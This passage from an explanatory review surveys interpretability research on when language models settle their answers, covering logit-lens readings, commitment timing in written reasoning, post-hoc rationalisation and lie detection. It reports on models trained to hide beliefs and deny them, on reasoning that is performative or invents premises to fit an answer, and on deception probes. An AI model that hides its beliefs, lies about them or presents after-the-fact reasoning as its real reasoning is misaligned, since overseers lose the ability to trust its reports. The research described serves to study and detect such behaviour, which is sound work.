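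A reading that shows no trace of a concept is also hard to interpret. When the model had to concentrate on both citrus fruits and farm animals while copying a sentence, words for both appeared at one token of the sentence and neither appeared at another. Both concepts were still available to the model, because later positions can attend to earlier ones. A researcher who checked only the token where neither appeared could easily conclude that they were no longer available.

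The lens may be less reliable for numbers. Gurnee and colleagues put number words into four kinds of question and swapped one number for another. At normal strength, none of the 48 swaps produced the matching answer, whereas 42 of 48 swaps between countries did. They suggest that the model may handle small integers in some other way, or that its representation of them may not line up with the lens directions. Swaps of intermediate results in an arithmetic problem did work, so the lens can pick up numbers in some cases. Still, if the lens showed no number after a model claimed to have picked one from 1 to 10, that would be weak evidence that the model hadn't picked one.

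### An item the model picks itself

A small experiment in the paper's appendix uses seven prompts in which the user asks the model to think of something from a category but not reveal it yet. The researchers later let the model name its answer, then check how highly the lens had ranked that answer while the model was still reading the request.

In the chat-trained model, the eventual answer already ranked at or near the top during the user's message. In the base model, it typically rose only when the model was responding. This is the lens result closest to an early hidden choice, and it counts against the idea that a model never represents an answer until someone asks for it.

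There are several reasons not to call it a commitment, however:

- Seven prompts are very few.
- The score uses the best rank that the answer reached at any token of the user's message, so a word has many chances to score well.
- The lens often shows many members of a category at once. In another experiment, after the model had read only a few animals from a list of 80, nearly all 80 ranked among the top 25 words in at least one layer, including those it hadn't read yet.

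If the prompt "think of an animal" activates representations of several animals, the animal the model names most often will probably be among the most strongly represented. When the model later has to name one, it may well produce that same animal. The early reading would then predict the answer correctly even if the model never used the early representation to choose it. The comparison with the base model doesn't rule this out, because the base model may have weaker tendencies to name particular animals.

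The researchers report no swap for these seven prompts. A useful test would replace the favoured animal with another only while the model reads the request, leave every later position alone, and check whether the model reveals the new animal. The swap should also change the model's answers to questions such as "Does it live in water?".

In a separate but similar experiment, they told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked it to report any it detected. When they began the model's reply with a claim that it had found one, the most likely next word was "elephant". "Elephant" also ranked highly in the lens at a comma in the user's message, well before the reply.

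The researchers then added a different concept, such as "lightning", to the activations only during the user's message. In most trials, that concept appeared at the right point in the model's answer and not before. So information present only in the activations at earlier positions can persist until a later question and determine the reply.

They also identified the attention heads that seem best suited to copying lens content from one position to another, about 1% of those in the relevant layers. Switching these heads off cut the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while switching off the same number of random heads did not cause a similar drop. Claude therefore has a mechanism for keeping an unwritten item and reporting it later. In this case, though, the researchers had inserted the item themselves, using a direction chosen because it makes the model say that word.

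## Finding when an answer is settled during written reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning may settle on an answer before the first sentence, partway through, or only at the end. The text doesn't show which, because a model can write a careful derivation of an answer it would have given anyway. Researchers have tried to find when the answer is settled by interrupting the reasoning, scoring the possible answers at every token, and probing the activations before the reasoning starts. These methods measure different things, so they can give different results for the same response.

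### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

The simplest method is to stop the model partway through its reasoning and ask for its answer. In 2023, Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight multiple-choice tests. The reasoning averaged four sentences. They cut it after each sentence, and also removed it entirely, then recorded how often the model's answer matched the one it gave after the full reasoning.

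The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three tests of school science, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra word problems. On the algebra problems, the early answers rarely matched the final one until the last two sentences of the reasoning.

In a second test, another model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there. One problem was to find the share of people who own at least four televisions, given that 30% own at least one and 24% of those own at least four. The answer is 7.2%. When the altered sentence gave 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. The eight tasks ranked in nearly the same order on both tests.

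A model can depend on its reasoning without gaining much from it. On a test of logical reasoning, accuracy rose by only one percentage point when the model reasoned first, yet cutting the reasoning short changed its answers more than on any other task except algebra. When Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, accuracy didn't rise, so the benefit of reasoning doesn't come just from the extra computation that more tokens allow.

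An unchanged answer is harder to interpret than a changed one. The model got 96% of the easiest science questions right without any reasoning, so on those questions it could work out the answer whenever it was asked. If the answer stays the same when the reasoning is cut short, the text so far was enough to produce it, but the model may have worked it out only when interrupted, which would be regeneration. An answer that stays the same after a planted mistake is also ambiguous, because the model may have noticed and corrected the mistake as it continued.

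### Where recent reasoning models settle

Recent reasoning models write much more than four sentences of reasoning. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) applied the cutting test to gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on hard problems in mathematics, logic and science. After each sentence, they ended the reasoning there, made the model answer, and recorded its answer and confidence.

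Confidence in the answer tended to rise sharply after one sentence rather than gradually. On one set of mathematics problems, gpt-oss-20b's largest rise after a single sentence was typically 4.6 times its second largest. The paper calls the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary. This boundary often came 13–23% of the way through Gemma's reasoning, but 43–68% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's.

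Before this boundary, a model was sometimes confident of a different answer, so a researcher who checked only at that point would have found an answer the model later dropped. Runs with such intermediate guesses were more than twice as long as runs that went straight to the final answer. Separate runs on the same problem also tended to include the same guesses, so the guesses depended more on the problem than on chance.

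The researchers then changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning by up to five. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, 61% of the answers stayed the same, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. When they changed half of the numbers, the figures were 27% and 72%.

This comparison isn't quite even, because the runs with altered later numbers still contained the intact earlier working, while the other runs ended at the boundary and had no intact working to fall back on. Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning it has little or no effect on the answer. That fits what happens when the reasoning is left unaltered. But changing half of the later numbers altered more than a quarter of the answers, so the model still reads this text and its answer can still change.

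### Scoring the answers at every token

Forcing an answer after each sentence shows only roughly when the model settles on one. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how strongly a model favours each possible answer at every token. The main experiments use Qwen3-4B, a small chat model. In one task, the model has to say whether the sum of four numbers is even. It fills in a five-line template: two partial sums, the total, "even" or "odd", and a verdict of "yes" or "no".

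Let ξ be the model's state after the text so far, and let y be a possible continuation with tokens y₁ to y_T, such as "Verdict: yes". Its score is the logarithm of its probability:

S(y | ξ) = Σ log p(yₜ | ξ, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

If an answer has several accepted wordings, the researchers add up their probabilities before taking the logarithm. The measure is the difference between the two scores:

δ = S(yes | ξ) − S(no | ξ).

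The share of the probability that goes to "yes" is then 1 / (1 + e^(−δ)). Suppose the model is in the middle of a sum, and gives "Verdict: yes" a probability of 0.0006 and "Verdict: no" a probability of 0.0002. Both are tiny because the next thing it will write is a number, but their ratio is 3 to 1. So δ is log 3, or about 1.1, and "yes" gets 75% of their combined probability.

The commitment time is the first token that meets these conditions:

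- δ favours the answer that the model will eventually give.
- δ is at least 2 in size, so that this answer gets at least 88%.
- δ doesn't switch to the other answer before the verdict appears.

The lead is the number of tokens from the commitment time to the verdict.

Suppose the numbers are 3, 5, 2 and 7, which add up to 17, and the model writes "no" at token 43. The δ values below are made up to show the calculation, and δ changes sign only where the table shows it.

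| Token | δ | Share for "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +2.4 | 92% |
| 26 | −2.6 | 7% |
| 30 | +0.5 | 62% |
| 33 | −3.1 | 4% |
| 38 | −1.2 | 23% |

At token 26 the model strongly favours "no", but it switches to "yes" at token 30, so token 26 isn't the commitment time. If token 33 is the first after that switch where δ reaches −2, the commitment time is 33 and the lead is 43 − 33 = 10 tokens. The value at token 38 is weaker but still favours "no", so it doesn't change the commitment time.

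With greedy decoding (temperature 0), letting the model finish its reasoning from each point can't show when it settled on an answer. The model reproduces the rest of its original text exactly, so even a continuation from the first token ends in the final answer, however late the model worked it out. The measure δ avoids this problem because it scores the verdict the model gives immediately at each point, without the remaining lines of reasoning.

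### What the lead measures

The average lead was 17 to 20 tokens in three versions of the even-or-odd task, and 31 tokens in a task where the model judged whether one sum was larger than another. A few long leads raised the averages in the even-or-odd versions, where the typical lead was only 9 or 10 tokens. When the researchers repeated the experiment with stricter formatting, the average leads fell to 3.5 to 13.7 tokens.

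The shortest leads are weak evidence that the model settled on its answer early. In the original template, the model writes "odd" on the line before the verdict. A reader could predict the verdict from that line, but the software counts the answer as given only when "yes" or "no" appears. A lead of four tokens may therefore mean only that the model is using the line it just wrote.

In the comparison task, the verdict came at about token 37, but the model had settled on it 31 tokens earlier, close to the start. This is probably because a model can often tell which of two sums is larger from the rough size of the numbers, whereas it needs the exact last digits to know whether a total is even.

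The same contrast appears with a rule for detecting commitments as they happen. The rule stopped as soon as δ reached 2 in absolute value and had kept the same sign for three tokens. In the comparison task, the answer favoured at that point matched the final answer 95% of the time. In the even-or-odd versions it matched 51–52% of the time, so the model's strong early preferences there predicted its final answer about as well as chance.

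The measure tracks the answer the model will give, whether or not it is correct. Qwen3-4B got 10 of the 64 comparison questions wrong, and in 8 of those it had committed to the wrong answer an average of about 19 tokens in advance. Zhang and colleagues tried to change δ by steering. The strongest steering moved δ by about 0.12 on average, compared with its average distance from zero of about 2.6, and no final answers changed. So δ precisely describes what the model favours, but the experiment doesn't identify anything inside the network that controls the answer.

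### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

Post hoc reasoning is easiest to demonstrate before the model has written any reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* covers five small chat models, two from the Gemma 2 family and three from Qwen 2.5. The models answered yes/no questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a social action is acceptable, whether a sentence about sports is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from some premises.

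The researchers read the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the reasoning. Their probe is a difference between two averages, like the directions that Maar and colleagues used to steer rhymes. Here the averages come from 500 training questions, split into "yes" and "no" answers:

w = μ_yes − μ_no.

The score for a new question is the cosine similarity between its activation and w. The measure of success is AUROC, where chance is 0.5. The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models, alongside the average effect of reasoning on accuracy.

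| Task | Probe score before reasoning | Average gain in accuracy from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 1 point |
| Social actions | 0.99–1.00 | 0 points |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 9 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 10 points |

The probes do best on the two kinds of question where reasoning doesn't help, and worst on logical deduction, where reasoning helps most. This is what we would expect if the models already had an answer to the first two kinds and had to work out the last. The pattern isn't perfect, though. Reasoning helped almost as much with sports questions, where the probes still did well. And on logical deduction, the larger Gemma model gained the most from reasoning, 24 points, but also had the highest probe score.

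The probe does more than recover the correct answer from the question. The smallest Qwen model got only 67% of the anachronism questions right after reasoning, yet the probe predicted its answers with a score of 0.99. Always predicting the correct answer would have scored far lower. A classifier trained on the wording of the questions might still learn which answers the model tends to give, and the paper doesn't report one.

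### Pushing the answer the other way

To test whether this direction affects the answer, the researchers added a multiple of w to the activations as the models wrote responses to questions they had previously answered correctly. In every model and task, this flipped more answers than adding equally large vectors in unrelated directions. The difference was greatest in the two largest models. Large vectors in unrelated directions also flipped up to about half of the answers, but that is the rate for a model that has become incoherent and picks between two options at random.

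The written reasoning often changed to suit the new answer. After a push towards "yes", one model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this to justify calling a sentence about sports plausible. In other cases the reasoning stayed correct but the answer contradicted it. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

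Most of the flipped responses were less tidy than these, so the steering evidently did more than replace one settled answer with another. A language model sorted the flipped responses into types. In a random sample of 200, there were 108 with both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow from what came before, 47 with an invented premise that supported the answer, and 40 with true premises and a conclusion that didn't follow.

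The steering also continued through the tokens of the final answer. Some flips may therefore come from the steering acting directly on the final choice between "yes" and "no", rather than changing an earlier answer. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest switching the steering off before the final sentence. The invented premises are better evidence, because there the steering had already changed what the model wrote before its answer.

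### An early answer can still change

The researchers also ran the cutting and corrupting tests on the same models. When they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Far more changed when they replaced it with false reasoning that implied the opposite answer. On the anachronism questions, where the probe was nearly perfect, an ellipsis changed at most 14% of answers, while false reasoning changed 52% to 78%.

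So these early answers are more like strong defaults than commitments in the strict sense, which would hold whatever came next. The model doesn't need its reasoning to reach the answer, and its own reasoning will usually support that answer, but a good enough argument for the other side will change it. Social judgements were firmer, with 10% to 38% overturned.

Results were weaker in GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model. The probe score was above 0.9 only for anachronisms, and even on that task, steering flipped hardly more answers than unrelated pushes did. The researchers suspect that training a model to reason makes its answer depend more on the words it writes. Alternatively, their steering method may not work on this model.

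### Easy questions and hard ones

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared MMLU, a broad set of exam questions that mostly test recall, with GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. At points throughout the reasoning, they tried to obtain the model's final answer in three ways:

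- A probe read it from the activations so far.
- The model had to answer immediately.
- Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning so far and named the answer if the text had given one away.

On MMLU, the first two methods were highly accurate from the start, long before the answer was clear from the text. The researchers call this performative reasoning. They measured it by how much faster the monitor's accuracy rose than the probe's, so 0 means the text and the activations progressed together. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.42 on MMLU and 0.01 on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS scored 0.44 and 0.23, so its text lagged somewhat behind its activations even on hard questions.

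The gap shows that the model hadn't revealed its answer, but not that it was hiding it. The researchers told the monitor not to rely on its own knowledge, so the monitor could hardly name an answer before the first step, even when the answer was obvious.

When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what people meant by the "New World Order", it wrote that it needed to recall the term and went over all four options three times. The probe's confidence in the final answer stayed above 90% throughout. On a question about Python, the probe first predicted an answer that was right for Python 2. The prediction changed at about the point where the model wrote that the question was about Python 3.

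On MMLU, the probe's confidence stayed above 90% throughout 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses. In those responses, the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation in 2.0% of steps, compared with 4.5% in the others. This suggests that such steps often reflect real uncertainty. But they still occur when the answer is settled, and Boppana and colleagues found no reliable link between when they occur and when the probe's confidence changes.

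When an answer is settled depends on the model's size as well as the question. In versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the probe was generally more accurate at the start of the reasoning in larger models. In the smallest, its accuracy began near chance and rose sharply only in the second half. A small model may have to work through a question that a large model can answer from memory.

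Scalena and colleagues found that the timing depended more on the model's family than on the task's difficulty. This can be reconciled with the results of Boppana and colleagues, who found the most performative reasoning on problems that the model could already answer correctly without reasoning. Scalena and colleagues excluded all of those problems. Among the harder problems that remain, a model's habits, such as how much it rechecks its work, may well matter more than difficulty.

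Both groups used their findings to stop the reasoning early. With a probe deciding when to stop, DeepSeek-R1 kept 97% of its accuracy on both MMLU and GPQA-Diamond while using 68% and 50% fewer tokens, respectively. Because the probe also supplied the answer, these results show that the answer was available at the stopping point but don't prove that the model had settled on it.

### When the writing does the work

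Other experiments on current open models show a similar division. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, read Gemma-3-4B's residual stream with tools that include the Jacobian lens. Before the model wrote any reasoning, the correct answer was already the top word for 89–92% of questions that needed only retrieval and 39–63% of questions that needed several steps. Wrong alternatives were the top word at most 5% of the time. In ordering puzzles, however, the answer appeared only when the model wrote its last steps.

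*Why2Speak* (2026) describes an especially clear case of a late decision, in a model that chooses whether to act or abstain. Through the first three quarters of the reasoning, a probe for the decision scored between 0.64 and 0.68, about the same as the 0.63 scored by a classifier that had only the text. At the end of the reasoning, the probe scored 0.98. That final score could partly reflect the explanation the model had just written, but the flat scores before it would be hard to explain if the model had decided at the start.

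Models also don't seem to plan their reasoning in detail. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), a probe's five best guesses at a future token included the right one more than half the time only when that token was one or two positions ahead. The probe could predict further ahead mainly in tasks whose reasoning follows a regular pattern. A model may therefore have settled on its answer to an easy question without having planned the steps that lead to it.

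### The answer or just the next name

A probe applied in the middle of the reasoning may detect the word the model is about to write rather than a decision about the answer. Reasoning often names several candidates, and just before each name, the activations must contain whatever the model needs to write it. If that name is also the final answer, the probe may succeed even if the model has not yet settled on it. A probe applied at the start of the reasoning avoids this problem.

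Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the candidate a model is about to name from its final answer by training a probe for each at the same positions. They used artificial puzzles and chose positions just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate, when it hadn't yet mentioned the right one. The probe for the next candidate was right 97% of the time. The probe for the final answer was right 22% of the time, compared with 19% for guessing.

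The probe could reliably identify the final answer only just before the model wrote it. It was right 18% of the time sixteen tokens before the model named the answer in its conclusion, and 86% of the time one token before. Llama-3.1-8B needed written reasoning to do better than chance on these puzzles, getting 18% right (chance) when it answered directly and 51% when it reasoned first.

The researchers also replaced the activations just before one name with those from just before another. This changed the next name in 70% of cases but the final answer in only 0.5%. Evidently the next name can change without changing the final answer, although the researchers had not decided in advance how small an effect on the answer would count as none.

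The order reversed on MMLU, where the probe for Qwen3-8B's final answer beat a baseline that always picks the most common letter by 63 percentage points, while the probe for the next letter beat its own baseline by 23. Even before the model had mentioned any option, the final-answer probe beat its baseline by 40 points. When the model was going to be wrong, the probe predicted its wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct answer only 12% of the time.

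Han and colleagues changed the model, the task, the positions and the type of probe between these experiments, so they can't tell which change reversed the result. The reversal does fit the contrast between exam questions and puzzles in the other studies. Anyone reading an answer from the middle of the reasoning should check whether the model is about to write that answer anyway.

### Reasoning towards a wrong answer

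An early answer may be wrong, and the reasoning may then fail to correct it. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. In 210 runs, the model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times. Nine of the ten correct answers came after long reasoning, but the model was usually wrong even when it reasoned at length.

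Jo then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Given activations from just before the model made its recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" in 15 of 22 runs (68%), compared with 17% of the time on activations from unrelated texts. It also answered "walk" beforehand in five of the six runs that ended in "drive", which suggests that the model started with the wrong answer and sometimes corrected it.

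This evidence is preliminary because it comes from one question, one model and one layer, with only six "drive" runs. The reading also comes just before the recommendation, in many runs after a long stretch of reasoning, so it doesn't show that the answer existed before the reasoning began. The readings became somewhat more frequent towards the recommendation, but this trend could easily be due to chance.

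The oracle's answers depended heavily on how Jo worded the question. When asked what answer the model would give, it found "walk" in 2 of 16 runs, even though the activations included the recommendation itself. When asked whether the model would say "walk" or "drive", it found "walk" in 11. The comparison with unrelated texts also has a weakness, because the oracle, like other readouts that rely on a language model, may infer "walk" from activations that represent only a trip of 100 metres. Jo shows that the oracle isn't simply repeating nearby words, but that doesn't rule out such an inference.

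A model can start from an answer the user suggests instead of its own first guess. In their 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to trace a calculation for which the user had proposed a result, and found that the model worked backwards from that result. For example, if the last step of a problem is to multiply a difficult quantity by 5, and the user suggests that the result is 4, a model can write 0.8 for the difficult quantity, because 0.8 × 5 = 4, and present this as a step towards the answer.

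Cutting the reasoning would show only that the answer didn't depend on that step. An attribution graph can show where the step came from, by tracing an influence from the user's suggested answer to the number that supposedly led to it. But each graph covers a single response, so it can't show how often the model works this way.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave several families of models multiple-choice questions with a planted hint, and studied responses that switched to the hinted option and justified it without mentioning the hint. Probes trained on activations from before the first word of reasoning could predict which responses would do this, so the information can't have come from the written reasoning. But the hint was in the prompt, so the probes may be detecting how strongly it has influenced the model rather than a finished decision to follow it.

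## What honesty checks can show about an earlier answer

A user tells a chatbot to think of a number from 1 to 10 and asks, "Is it 7?" The chatbot says "no". Five questions later, the user asks for the number, and the chatbot says it was 7. The "no" was a lie only if the model already held 7 when it said it. If it held no number, "no" was just a likely reply to a guess, and the model came up with 7 when asked for the answer.

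Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, define a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. Shkolnikov uses a stricter definition of deceit, which also requires an intent to mislead in pursuit of some objective. On either definition, a checker has to show what the model held when it answered. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, accept any of the following as evidence that a model believes something:

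- The conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as the output of a tool.
- The model reliably says it once the checker removes any pressure to say otherwise.
- The model could not have done well in training without learning it.

These tests work better for facts than for secret choices. A number that a model claims to have picked is not in the text, and the model didn't learn it in training. A model that always answers 17 would pass the test of removing pressure, even if it hadn't picked a number before someone asked.

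### False answers from the random draw

In September 2026, Shkolnikov tested whether a false answer shows that the model had given it a higher probability than the true one. He put a twenty-line equipment log into the conversation and asked yes-or-no counting questions, such as whether more than four entries recorded something going offline. His software read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" before an answer was sampled.

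Many sampling rules discard unlikely tokens before drawing one. The rule in this experiment left the false answer available in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one sampled answer in five was false, sometimes even though the model had given the true answer a higher probability. If the one-in-five rate held for both models, false answers would make up about 5% of all Gemma's answers and just over 1% of Qwen's. The one-in-five rate may also include some questions on which the model had miscounted and given the wrong answer a higher probability.

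Shkolnikov also had a random selector, instead of the model, choose "yes" or "no". The selector returned the false answer about 53% of the time, close to the half expected by chance, although the models favoured the true answer in most cases. When the selector was wrong, anyone who saw only the transcript would find a false statement about a log that the model had just read, and could easily take it for a lie.

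The draw also affects checks that repeat a question. If a model gives the true answer a probability of 0.8, two independent draws will disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Nearly a third of such checks would therefore find inconsistent answers even though the model's state had not changed.

### Asking the question another way

A common check is to reword a question and compare the answers. If the model stored an answer and reports it honestly, the answers should agree, but they can also agree if it regenerates the same one each time. A model that lies consistently will also pass. Agreement is therefore weak evidence that an answer was stored.

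Disagreement between answers is more informative than agreement, but it has several possible causes. The model may have lied in one of its answers, sampling may have picked an unlikely token, or the model may have had no stored answer and computed a new one from each wording.

Shkolnikov raises this last possibility as an objection to a study by Zhaomin Wu and colleagues. Wu's team asked models whether one person could contact another under a set of rules, then asked a simpler question, and treated the later answer as evidence of what the model had believed. But the model may only be able to solve the simpler version, just as a student can get a long multiplication wrong and a short one right without having lied about the first.

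A model's activations can also contain a better answer than the one the model gives. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained linear probes on three open models playing games with hidden information, including a form of poker. They also asked the models directly about the hidden facts, such as an opponent's card. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers in four of five tasks.

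To check whether their probes were doing the inference themselves, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of predictor on the information stated in the prompt. This predictor did nearly as well as the probe at estimating how often an opponent chose each action, but stayed near chance on two harder tasks. So the models had computed something useful that they often failed to report. When a probe finds the right answer but the model gives a wrong one, this kind of failure is a simpler explanation than a lie.

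Rewording the question is a poor check if the model can still see its first answer. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that a model tends to stick to an earlier answer that it sees as its own. The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to a different model. The model then changed its mind 33.2% of the time with the answer shown and 31.3% with it hidden, which is not a significant difference. A reworded question in the same conversation may therefore get the same answer because the model is sticking to what it already wrote. Asking it in a branch of the conversation that leaves out the first answer avoids this.

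### Asking "why did you choose that?"

An explanation is even weaker evidence of an earlier state, because the choice and the reason may both be new. In Shkolnikov's guessing game, the models justified whichever option the random draw had selected. All the runs had the same internal state until the draw, so the stated reasons can't explain why their choices differed.

The models repeated a reason that the prompt had supplied, but this doesn't test whether they could report a reason held only in their activations. Even if a model stored its choice, it may have stored nothing about why it made that choice.

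Models will sometimes justify a choice they didn't make. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked fifteen models to pick the better of two responses, then told them they had picked the other one and asked what made it stronger. DeepSeek-V3 had first preferred a response because it steered the discussion towards a solution. When told it had picked the other response, it praised that one for answering the request directly and called its original choice confusing.

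Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false attribution at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of trials. In all of these trials, the conversation still included the model's original choice and the reasons it had given. Wu then repeated the test with only the choice in the conversation. Acceptance rose significantly in four models, most sharply in DeepSeek-R1, where it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught almost every false attribution. Models were also more likely to accept the wrong choice when their original preference was weak.

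Wu concludes that some models detect the swap by matching the text of their earlier reasoning, which seems likely for DeepSeek-R1. But a model may also accept a false statement because the user made it. When users explicitly pressured the models to abandon their choice, the median model gave in 91% of the time. Accepting the wrong choice therefore doesn't show that the model had lost track of the right one.

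A persuasive explanation of an error doesn't show that a model has access to the cause either. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to identify text by a teenage author, then were told the correct answer and explained their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotypes in 68 of 114 explanations, far more often than the others, and in the passages the researchers read, it was describing its own reasoning. In separate trials, it had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence of the six. It had no memory of its explanations in those trials, so it couldn't have learned from them.

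### When a self-report depends on earlier activations

Some self-reports do depend on what the model computed earlier. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, 2025), researchers showed Claude a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. They wrote its reply for it, using an unrelated word such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Claude usually called it an accident.

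The researchers then ran the conversation again and added a direction for "bread" to the activations at the original sentence, before the inserted reply. This time, Claude Opus 4.1 often accepted that it had intended the word. It also made up a reason for having thought of bread. The researchers knew this reason was false because they had put the concept there.

They repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words, and included several controls:

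- Adding the direction for a different word tested whether any disturbance would make the model accept the reply.
- Adding the right direction only after the inserted reply, at the question about intent, did not have the same effect.
- Asking the model to copy the sentence checked that it could still read the original text.

So Claude's answer about its intention depended on both its state before the reply and the visible words. This is good evidence against the view that models always answer such questions from the text alone. It is less certain what information in that state affected the answer. The added direction may have acted like an earlier intention to say "bread". Or it may have made the sentence seem to be about bread, so that a model judging afresh whether "bread" was a natural reply would answer yes. The copying test makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it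 out, because a model can copy a sentence exactly even when its representation of the subject has changed.

The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in other Claude models. In a related test, even under the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected and named a concept added to its activations only about 20% of the time. So a model can have some access to its earlier state even though most of its claims about that state are unreliable.

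A second experiment found the same kind of dependence in an open model. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, asked Llama-3.1-70B to answer a question and then say whether someone else had written the start of its answer. They used pairs of prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". After the model had answered one prompt, they replaced the cached keys and values at the user's words with those from the other prompt and left everything at the answer unchanged.

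A swap that made the stored question disagree with the answer could lead the model to report tampering with an answer it had written freely. This happened in all eight subject areas for at least one timing of the swap. The reverse swap made the model fail to report real tampering. In the five areas where it normally reported tampering, the probability of a report was between 0.56 and 0.99 without the swap. With the swap, it fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth.

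The swap worked even when it came just before the model gave its verdict. Llama therefore seems to compare its answer with stored information only when someone asks, forming a new verdict partly from that earlier information. G. and Lindsey describe the stored information as the model's intended topic. But activations from "Describe haggis" also encode a request for haggis. If the answer is about pizza, the model can detect a mismatch with the request without using any record of which food it had intended to discuss. A swap between two runs with the same request but different intentions would be a better test, though identical text can't produce such a pair.

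Models can also recognise inserted text by reading it. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that leading models could distinguish their own output from inserted text better than chance, but sometimes relied on style, formatting or whether the text did the task well. A model can therefore correctly answer "I didn't write that" without using an earlier intention.

### Asking "did you lie?"

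If a model says something false and later answers "yes" to "did you lie?", it may be reporting that it believed the statement was false when it wrote it. It may also have reread the statement and only then noticed the error, in which case the "yes" is a correction. A "no" is just as ambiguous, because it may be a second lie, an honest report of a mistake, or a repetition of the earlier answer.

To test lie detectors properly, researchers need cases where they know that the model believed something other than what it said. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have learned to produce those words without any internal sense that they are false.

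Cooney and colleagues trained 13 new models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with seven types of hidden behaviour. One type treats the user as female. When translating a sentence into French, it reasons that the user is a woman and picks feminine word endings. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasons that it knows the gender but should deny it, then answers that it has no such information. The researchers kept only conversations in which the written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also tested whether the belief affected unfamiliar tasks. On questions where gender was relevant, the gender-trained models based on Qwen 3.6 used the intended gender 78% of the time.

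They compared four detectors:

- A separate language model read the whole conversation, including the reasoning, and judged whether the model had lied.
- A probe, based on earlier work at Apollo Research, read the activations during the statement itself.
- A second probe read the activations at the model's "yes" or "no" to a question such as "did you lie in the last message?".
- A classifier used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated follow-up questions.

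The table compares the specially trained models with models that were prompted to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers that pass, so 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | Prompted lies: balanced accuracy | Trained lies: balanced accuracy | Trained lies: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe during the statement | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Probe after "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
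| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected conversations in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

The AUROC column suggests that some of the drop comes from the researchers' choice of thresholds. They set each one so that the detector would flag 1% of ordinary responses. The first probe still ranked a random lie above a random honest answer 75% of the time, but at its threshold it barely separated the two. Thresholds also affected earlier results. Cooney and colleagues found an apparent error in the original Apollo probe's code, and correcting it cut the share of lies caught from at least 96% to 73% at a nominal 1% false alarm rate.

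This work also involves a circularity, which the researchers acknowledge. To verify a lie, they must first detect the hidden belief by some other method. Their tests therefore leave out lies that no available method can identify, and those may be the hardest to detect.

### What a deception probe responds to

Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results in October 2026, including on models trained by Cooney and colleagues. They trained larger probes on about 153,000 conversations, using activations from six layers and from every token in the last exchange. In one test, two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, but only one had the goal and was lying. With the reasoning removed, the lie couldn't be identified from the text, but the probe separated the two denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

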